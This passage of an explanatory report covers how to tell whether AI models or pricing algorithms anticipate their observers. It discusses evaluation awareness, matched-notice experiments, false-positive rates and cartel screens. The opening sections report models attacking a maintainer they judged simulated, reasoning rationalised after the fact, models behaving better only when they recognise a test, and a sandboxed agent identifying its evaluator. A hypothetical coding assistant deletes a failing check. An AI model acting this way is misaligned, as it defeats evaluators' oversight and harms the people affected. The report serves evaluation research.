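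If the model had carried out the attacks because it believed the maintainer was simulated, they should have become rarer as evidence against that belief accumulated. The replays count against that explanation but do not rule it out. The model may have reasoned differently during the task than when answering a question, or it may have recognised the replay itself as a simulation. The researchers left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of this comparison because it recognised simulations too often for them to trust the results. UK AISI had reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. UK AISI's results do not show how much of that behaviour would carry over to a setting the model believed was real.

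In the replays, six of the seven models often attacked after edits that led them to say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the models were asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three, all from Anthropic, showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour.

The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack, and its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may explain part of its improvement over earlier models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or test awareness made the newer models behave better. The replays can't settle this because they varied only whether the maintainer seemed real, and an evaluator would also need to vary whether the replay seemed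 to be a test.

### What written reasoning can show

Mythos 5 often wrote that the maintainer was simulated, and it gave bad reasons. In one case, it cited the project's file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. That pattern fits a model that has already settled on a plan and is producing reasons for it, so a written statement of belief may result from a decision instead of causing it.

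Models also mention tests when there is no test. In Donnelly and colleagues' figures, the original Qwen3.5-27B wrote that a request was meant to evaluate it on 14.0% of HarmBench prompts and 9.5% of prompts from real users. If an observer initially considers the two sources equally likely, such a statement should raise the probability of HarmBench from 50% to about 60%, and its absence should lower it to about 49%. For StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the rate was 7.5%, lower than for real users, so the statement would be slight evidence against a test. Some of the real users were probably trying to provoke the model, which may explain part of the overlap, but an outside observer would encounter the same mix of users.

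Researchers can also edit a model's written reasoning and check whether its behaviour changes, but the results conflict. Donnelly and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which adding or removing statements about evaluation changed how often models took covert actions, and a 2026 study of open models in which such edits had little effect on answers. Another 2026 study found that models trained on information about how evaluations work may behave more safely without mentioning a test. Written reasoning can suggest what to vary in an experiment, but it can't replace the experiment. Outsiders get no written reasoning from some deployed models and may see only a summary from others.

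### A matched comparison

Suppose a chatbot refuses 95% of harmful requests in a safety test but only 80% in real use. It might recognise the test and behave better, or the requests may differ. Suppose the test contains only blunt requests, while 60% of the harmful requests from real users are disguised as fiction or research. A chatbot that refuses 95% of blunt requests and 70% of disguised ones would produce exactly these figures without recognising the test (0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80%).

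Differences in tools and users can have the same effect. A model that can run code only in real use has more ways to cause harm there. Real users also write long conversations, make mistakes and press a model that refuses, whereas many tests consist of a single message. To rule out these explanations, an evaluator has to keep the task, the tools, the length of the conversation and the user's behavior the same, and change only the sign that the model is being tested.

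In one possible test, a coding assistant has to repair a program but could instead delete the check that keeps failing. The evaluator gives separate copies of the model the same files and request, and randomly assigns each copy one of five notices.

| Notice | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Shows how often the model deletes the check anyway |
| A sentence about office opening hours | Shows the effect of adding any sentence |
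| This is a test, and an engineer will review the work | Main comparison |
| This is live work, and an engineer will review it | Differs from the main comparison only in whether it is a test |
| This is a test, and nobody will review the work | Differs from the main comparison only in whether anyone will look |

The last three notices separate being tested from being reviewed, which most tests combine. If the model deletes the check equally often in reviewed tests and in reviewed live work, but more often when nobody will look, its behaviour depends on the review and not on the test. That would be closer to acting on a prediction about the observer, although training might have given the model a habit of taking care whenever a prompt mentions a review. A less familiar notice would be more informative. For example, the evaluator could announce that this week the engineer will read only the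 model's written summary and not the code. If the model immediately began deleting the check and leaving the deletion out of the summary, that would be much better evidence that it was predicting what the engineer would notice, because a general habit of taking care under review would not lead it to treat the code and the summary differently.

The evaluator should repeat the comparison with different wordings and formats, since Nayan and colleagues found that both can change the result. They also recommend running identical harmless prompts to measure noise. Small effects take many runs to detect. For example, an evaluator would need about 820 independent runs with each notice to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in some behaviour from 18% to 13%. Using the same tasks with every notice would usually reduce that number.

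Even a careful comparison depends on the model believing the notice. A model may not believe that a task is live work, and its surroundings can reveal who the evaluator is. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an AI agent confined to a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, had worked out the institute's name and inferred the identity of one of its operators. The evaluator can ask other copies of the model whether the task looks like a test, but their answers have the same weaknesses as answers to any direct question.

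Starting from real conversations helps. OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025 that evaluators remove the last reply from a real conversation and have the model under test write a new one. But the earlier replies may come from another model. Li and colleagues found that even after a model rewrote up to nine messages at the end of a conversation, its test score depended on which model had written the original.

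An outsider can send matched prompts through the ordinary public service, where they arrive among real requests, but can rarely see how the model responds to other people. The company can use its own records to compare the model's responses to test prompts with its responses to other users. It can also randomly vary a notice in live use, if the law and its users' interests allow it.

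## How often would a detector accuse a system that only reacts?

A detector makes a *false positive* when it flags a reactive system as anticipating other agents. Every method described so far can produce false positives. If few of the monitored systems anticipate other agents, most accusations can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low.

### When few systems anticipate

Suppose an authority monitors 10,000 pricing systems, and 1% of them (the *base rate*) anticipate their rivals. The authority's detector catches 90% of the 100 systems that anticipate and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 that only react. That gives 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so about 15% of the flags are right. If the false-positive rate were 0.1% instead of 5%, there would be about 10 wrong flags, and 90% of the flags would be right.

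If b is the base rate, s the share of anticipating systems that the detector catches and f its false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

The table keeps s at 90%.

| Base rate | Flags that are right if f is 5% | Flags that are right if f is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 47% |
| 1% | 15% | 90% |
| 10% | 67% | 99% |

Raising the detector's threshold reduces false positives but also makes the detector miss more anticipating systems. Suppose the detector gives every system a score, and the scores of both groups follow bell curves of the same width. A threshold that only 0.1% of reactive systems exceed would catch 44% of anticipating systems instead of 90%. To keep catching 90%, the authority would need a little over twice as much independent data on each system.

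The authority also has to estimate the base rate, b. If the detector flags a share F of all systems, then b = (F − f)/(s − f), but this estimate depends heavily on f. The German petrol study, for example, classified about 20% of stations as adopters of pricing software. If its method caught 90% of adopters and wrongly flagged 5% of the other stations, about 18% of all stations had adopted the software. If it wrongly flagged 15% of the other stations, about 7% had.

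### What a second test adds

The authority could run another test on the 585 flagged systems. Suppose this test also catches 90% of anticipating systems and wrongly flags 5% of reactive ones. If its errors are independent of the detector's, it flags 81 of the 90 anticipating systems and about 25 of the 495 reactive ones, so 77% of the systems flagged by both tests are anticipating. The improvement is much smaller if the two tests tend to make the same mistakes.

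| Share of the wrong flags that the second test repeats | Correct flags left | Wrong flags left | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent errors) | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 20% | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| 50% | 81 | 248 | 25% |
| 80% | 81 | 396 | 17% |

In the last row, the extra test makes the detector miss nine more systems that anticipate and raises the share of flags that are correct by only two percentage points.

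When two tests make the same mistake, it is usually because one innocent cause affects both. A simple rule for matching rivals' prices can make a petrol station respond faster and change its prices more often, so tests of response speed and of how often prices change would both wrongly flag it. A regret audit and a forced deviation share fewer errors. The audit may flag a seller that has never learned that undercutting pays (spurious collusion), but that seller won't retaliate when a rival cuts its price. The forced deviation may flag a Q-learner that has learned to retaliate, but the Q-learner won't respond to an announcement about next week's prices. An authority should therefore choose a second test that avoids the first one's mistakes, even if it is less accurate overall.

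### Many looks and many features

Each time the authority tests a reactive system, a detector with a 5% false-positive rate has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. Over m independent tests with false-positive rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^m. At a 5% rate, this is 46% for 12 monthly tests and 64% for a single test of each of 20 features. Testing all 20 features every month for a year would produce about 12 false alarms for each reactive system.

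The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the acceptable overall false-positive rate by the number of tests. With 240 tests and a target of 5% for the whole year, each test is allowed a false-positive rate of about 0.02%. This works even if the tests are correlated, but it makes misses much more common. With the bell curves above, a test that caught 90% of anticipating systems at the 5% level would catch about 27% at the 0.02% level.

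An authority with thousands of systems to check may care more about the share of its flags that are wrong. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* controls this share. For each system, the analyst calculates a p-value, the chance that a reactive system would look at least as suspicious, and ranks the p-values from smallest to largest. The analyst then finds the last one in the ranking that is no larger than

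k × q / m,

where k is its rank, m is the number of systems and q is the acceptable share of wrong flags, and flags every system up to that point. With 10,000 systems and q at 10%, the limit is 0.001% for the smallest p-value and 0.1% for the hundredth. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive correlation, and a stricter version covers every kind of dependence.

An analyst who checks one system repeatedly can keep a running *likelihood ratio*, which measures how much more probable the record is under an anticipating rule than under a reactive one. If the system follows the reactive rule, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the analyst checks. But this bound requires the analyst to specify the reactive rule exactly, and nobody outside the company knows what rule the system would follow if it were only reacting.

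All these corrections assume the analyst counts every test. An analyst who tries several time windows and reports only the one that produced a break has run more tests than the correction accounts for.

### Building a comparison population

To measure the false-positive rate directly, an analyst can run known reactive systems in the same environment and count how often the detector flags them. This extends the model-recovery test from fitted learning rules to any detector. The steps are:

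1. Build a simulated market with the real one's costs, demand, number of sellers and frequency of price changes.
2. Fill it with reactive systems of many kinds, including fixed matching rules, Q-learners with different settings and starting values, and learners that use the payoffs of options they did not take.
3. Give the detector only what an outsider would see, for as long as the real record lasts, and repeat every search over dates and features that the analyst ran on the real data.
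4. Count the flags for each kind of system separately.
5. Repeat with systems that anticipate by design, to find out how many the detector catches.

Low false-positive rates take many runs to establish. If the detector flags none of 100 simulated systems, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the analyst needs about 3,000 runs with no flags. The runs must also be independent, so 3,000 weeks from one simulated market would not be enough.

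An average false-accusation rate can mislead because it depends on the mix of systems. Suppose the detector flags 1% of fixed rules and 41% of Q-learners that have learned to retaliate. The average is 5% in a population with nine fixed rules for every Q-learner, and 21% in one with equal numbers of each. The gap between the two kinds of system could be even larger for a detector that relied on forced deviations. If a loss from a forced price cut counted as proof of anticipation, the detector would flag nearly every Q-learner in the 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, though none of them forecasts anything.

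Hespanhol and Aswani describe honest behaviour with a formula instead of a simulation. Their test estimates how far each pair of prices is from equilibrium and checks whether these distances follow an assumed distribution, which is exponential in their experiments. The analyst chooses the false-positive rate in advance, but the test achieves that rate only if real competitors' distances from equilibrium follow the assumed distribution. A seller could also fail the test because the model of demand is wrong.

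### When real systems differ from simulated ones

Commercial software may combine a learning algorithm with price limits, manual overrides and occasional retraining, any of which could trigger a detector that had been tested only on textbook algorithms. A competition authority could reduce this problem by also testing the detector on real systems whose software is already known to the authority. Sweden's authority, for example, could run the detector on petrol stations known to use rule-based pricing and count how many it flags. However, the managers who write those pricing rules may anticipate rivals.

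False alarms cluster when systems share a supplier. Suppose each of 20 suppliers provides the software for 495 of the 9,900 reactive systems, and the detector flags either all of a supplier's systems or none. With a 5% false-positive rate, the authority would still get 495 wrong flags on average, but it would have a 36% chance of getting none and a 26% chance of getting 990 or more. If the detector misjudged just one supplier's program, the authority could see 495 sellers flagged in the same month and might think it had found a conspiracy.

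Systems from different suppliers can also respond to the same event. According to the AFM, a false post on X in April 2025 about a pause in US tariffs moved the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain within minutes. Programs that read the same news could have bought at the same time without predicting one another. The analyst can reproduce such shocks in the simulation, or compare a flagged system with others that faced the same shock but use different software and data.

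The standard corrections do not solve this problem. In the Ethereum auctions that Xu and colleagues studied, honest bidders were so correlated that a threshold corrected only for the number of pairs would have been 20 to 32 times too low to keep false positives at 5%.

### How cartel screens have performed

Nobody has measured these error rates for detectors of anticipation in live markets. The closest evidence comes from bid-rigging, where researchers use screens, which are statistics about the bids in a tender, such as how widely they vary. A machine-learning program learns which values go with collusion, and researchers can test the screens on tenders that investigators have already shown to be collusive.

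*A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) compares the statistical screens that Huber and Imhof published in 2019 with a version that also calculates them for every subgroup of bids. When all the bidders belonged to the cartel, the machine-learning methods classified 81–83% of tenders correctly. When competitive bidders also took part, Huber and Imhof's screens alone classified 61–77% correctly, and the newer version classified 67–84% correctly.

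Even 84% accuracy would be a poor basis for accusations in a market with few cartels. Suppose 1% of 10,000 tenders are collusive, and the screen correctly classifies 84% of the collusive tenders and 84% of the honest ones. It would flag 84 collusive tenders and 1,584 honest ones, so only about 5% of its flags would be right. A screen that flagged nothing would classify 99% of the tenders correctly.

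Two other measures separate these errors. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway contracts, reports *recall*, the share of true cartel cases that the program catches, and *precision*, the share of cases it flags as cartels that really are cartels. A screen's precision on a test set may not carry over to a real market, because precision changes with the base rate.

Even recall and the false-positive rate may be worse in a new market. *On suspicious tracks* and *Detecting bid-rigging coalitions in different countries and auction formats* (2021), which used data from Italy, Japan and Switzerland, split their data at random into training and test sets. Bids from the same cartel can end up in both sets, so the results may show only how well a program recognises more bids from a cartel it was trained on.

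### How many market-abuse alerts lead anywhere

In the first half of 2011, Australia's securities regulator, ASIC, recorded 23,494 trading alerts from its surveillance and referred 35 matters for investigation. In the same months of later years, there were 22,225 alerts and 36 referrals in 2012 (ASIC, 2012), 20,938 and 25 in 2013 (ASIC, 2013), and 17,091 and 21 in 2014. Over the four periods, there was about one referral for every 700 alerts.

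These figures are old and give only a rough idea of how many alerts were justified. According to Finance Magnates' *ASIC Releases Sixth Supervision Report*, an alert only indicates unusual trading, and ASIC also used information from the market to find possible misconduct. Some referrals may therefore not have begun as alerts, while others may have combined several. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent trading that sets off an alert. ASIC's figures do not include that share, so one referral per 700 alerts does not imply a false-positive rate of more than 99%.

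European figures count reports but not the alerts behind them. National authorities received 5,981 suspicious transaction and order reports in 2024, according to ESMA's *Report On Suspicious Transaction and Order Reports (STORs)* (2025). Firms that arrange or execute trades must file one when they have a "reasonable suspicion" of insider dealing or manipulation, so someone has usually judged the evidence before the authority sees it. In *Market surveillance by persons professionally arranging or executing transactions* (2026), ACER, the EU's energy regulator, expects people to screen automated alerts before submitting them, and warns that reports based only on alerts add volume without helping investigators much.

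Too few reports can also be a problem. ACER found that 65 of the energy exchanges, brokers and other intermediaries it surveyed had procedures for reporting suspicious trades, but only 30 had submitted a relevant report in the year to June 2025. It suggests some may set their thresholds too high. ACER (2026) counted 204 reports from intermediaries in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, but the rise could reflect more abuse or better reporting.

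Estimating how much a detector misses requires checking cases it did not flag. France's financial markets regulator, the AMF, checked a sample of potentially suspicious trades at five asset managers for any that the firms' systems had missed. It also found that four of the five never reviewed alerts they had closed without further action. An authority that monitors pricing algorithms could investigate a small random sample of unflagged systems as closely as the flagged ones, which would also let it estimate the base rate.

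### What the two errors cost

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on what the authority plans to do with it. Let p be the probability that a flagged system really anticipates others. B is the benefit of a response if it does, and H is the harm of the same response if the system only reacts. The response is worthwhile if pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which means that p must be greater than

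H / (H + B).

The ratios in the next table are invented, but their order is plausible for a market in which an authority can run harmless probes.

| Response | Harm if wrong : benefit if right | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | 1 : 50 | 2% |
| A probe | 1 : 10 | 9% |
| A demand for records | 1 : 3 | 25% |
| A restriction | 9 : 1 | 90% |

With these ratios, a flag that is right 15% of the time justifies closer watching and a harmless probe. If a second test with independent errors agrees, the probability that the flag is right rises to 77%, which is enough to demand records but not to restrict the system. If the second test agrees but repeats 80% of the first one's mistakes, the probability is only 17%, and the authority has no good reason to do more than probe.

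A restriction also requires evidence of harm, because anticipating other agents is not an offence. If an authority can show that a reactive system harms customers, it can act without proving anticipation.

The ratios differ between fields. In competition law, a wrong accusation can leave an innocent seller with large legal fees. It may also discourage other sellers from matching price cuts, which would harm the customers the competition authority wants to protect. A miss lets high prices continue, and the cost grows with every sale. A live forced deviation affects customers too, so the authority should usually demand records first and then probe a copy of the algorithm in a simulation. Meanwhile, it can watch how the seller responds to natural events, such as a rival's closure, at almost no cost.

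Financial supervisors already have the order logs, so closer watching takes little extra effort. If they miss something, they can return to the logs later, but the harm to other traders may be impossible to undo. A wrong accusation can also harm people who are not accused. If market makers stop offering to trade because ordinary cancellations might look like spoofing, trading becomes more expensive for everyone. These reasons support a gradual approach like the one described in CIRO's *Trade Surveillance*, in which Canada's investment regulator moves from surveillance to a preliminary investigation and refers a case for enforcement only when it finds evidence of a violation.

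Regulators can demand records before they have proof. ACER's *REMIT Quarterly Q4 2025* says the agency can require information and inspect premises while it investigates possible market abuse, but national regulators make the final decision. For a trading algorithm, the most useful records would be the ones the AFM wants firms to keep of retraining and other changes. The AFM also favours closer scrutiny of opaque systems, which is reasonable because outsiders have fewer ways to check them, but opacity does not make a system more likely to anticipate others.

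In AI evaluation, a wrong accusation may delay a useful model or lead its developer to try to fix a problem that doesn't exist. Missing real anticipation could be much worse, because the developer may give millions of users a model that behaves well only in tests. Probes are also easy to run, since an evaluator can repeat a task with a different notice without affecting customers or markets. Evaluators should therefore probe even on weak evidence, such as a single unexplained difference between two versions of a test.

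They also examine far fewer systems than a market regulator does. If 5 of 20 models anticipate their evaluators, the detector from the first example would produce an average of 4.5 correct flags and 0.75 wrong ones, so about 86% of its flags would be right. That would justify asking the developer for training records and perhaps delaying a flagged model's release for more tests. It is just short of the 90% needed for a lasting restriction at the ratio in the table, but an evaluator who considered a miss as bad as a wrong restriction would need only 50%. Nobody knows whether a quarter of models is a realistic base rate, and if several of the 20 are versions of the same model, the detector may be wrong about all of them at once.
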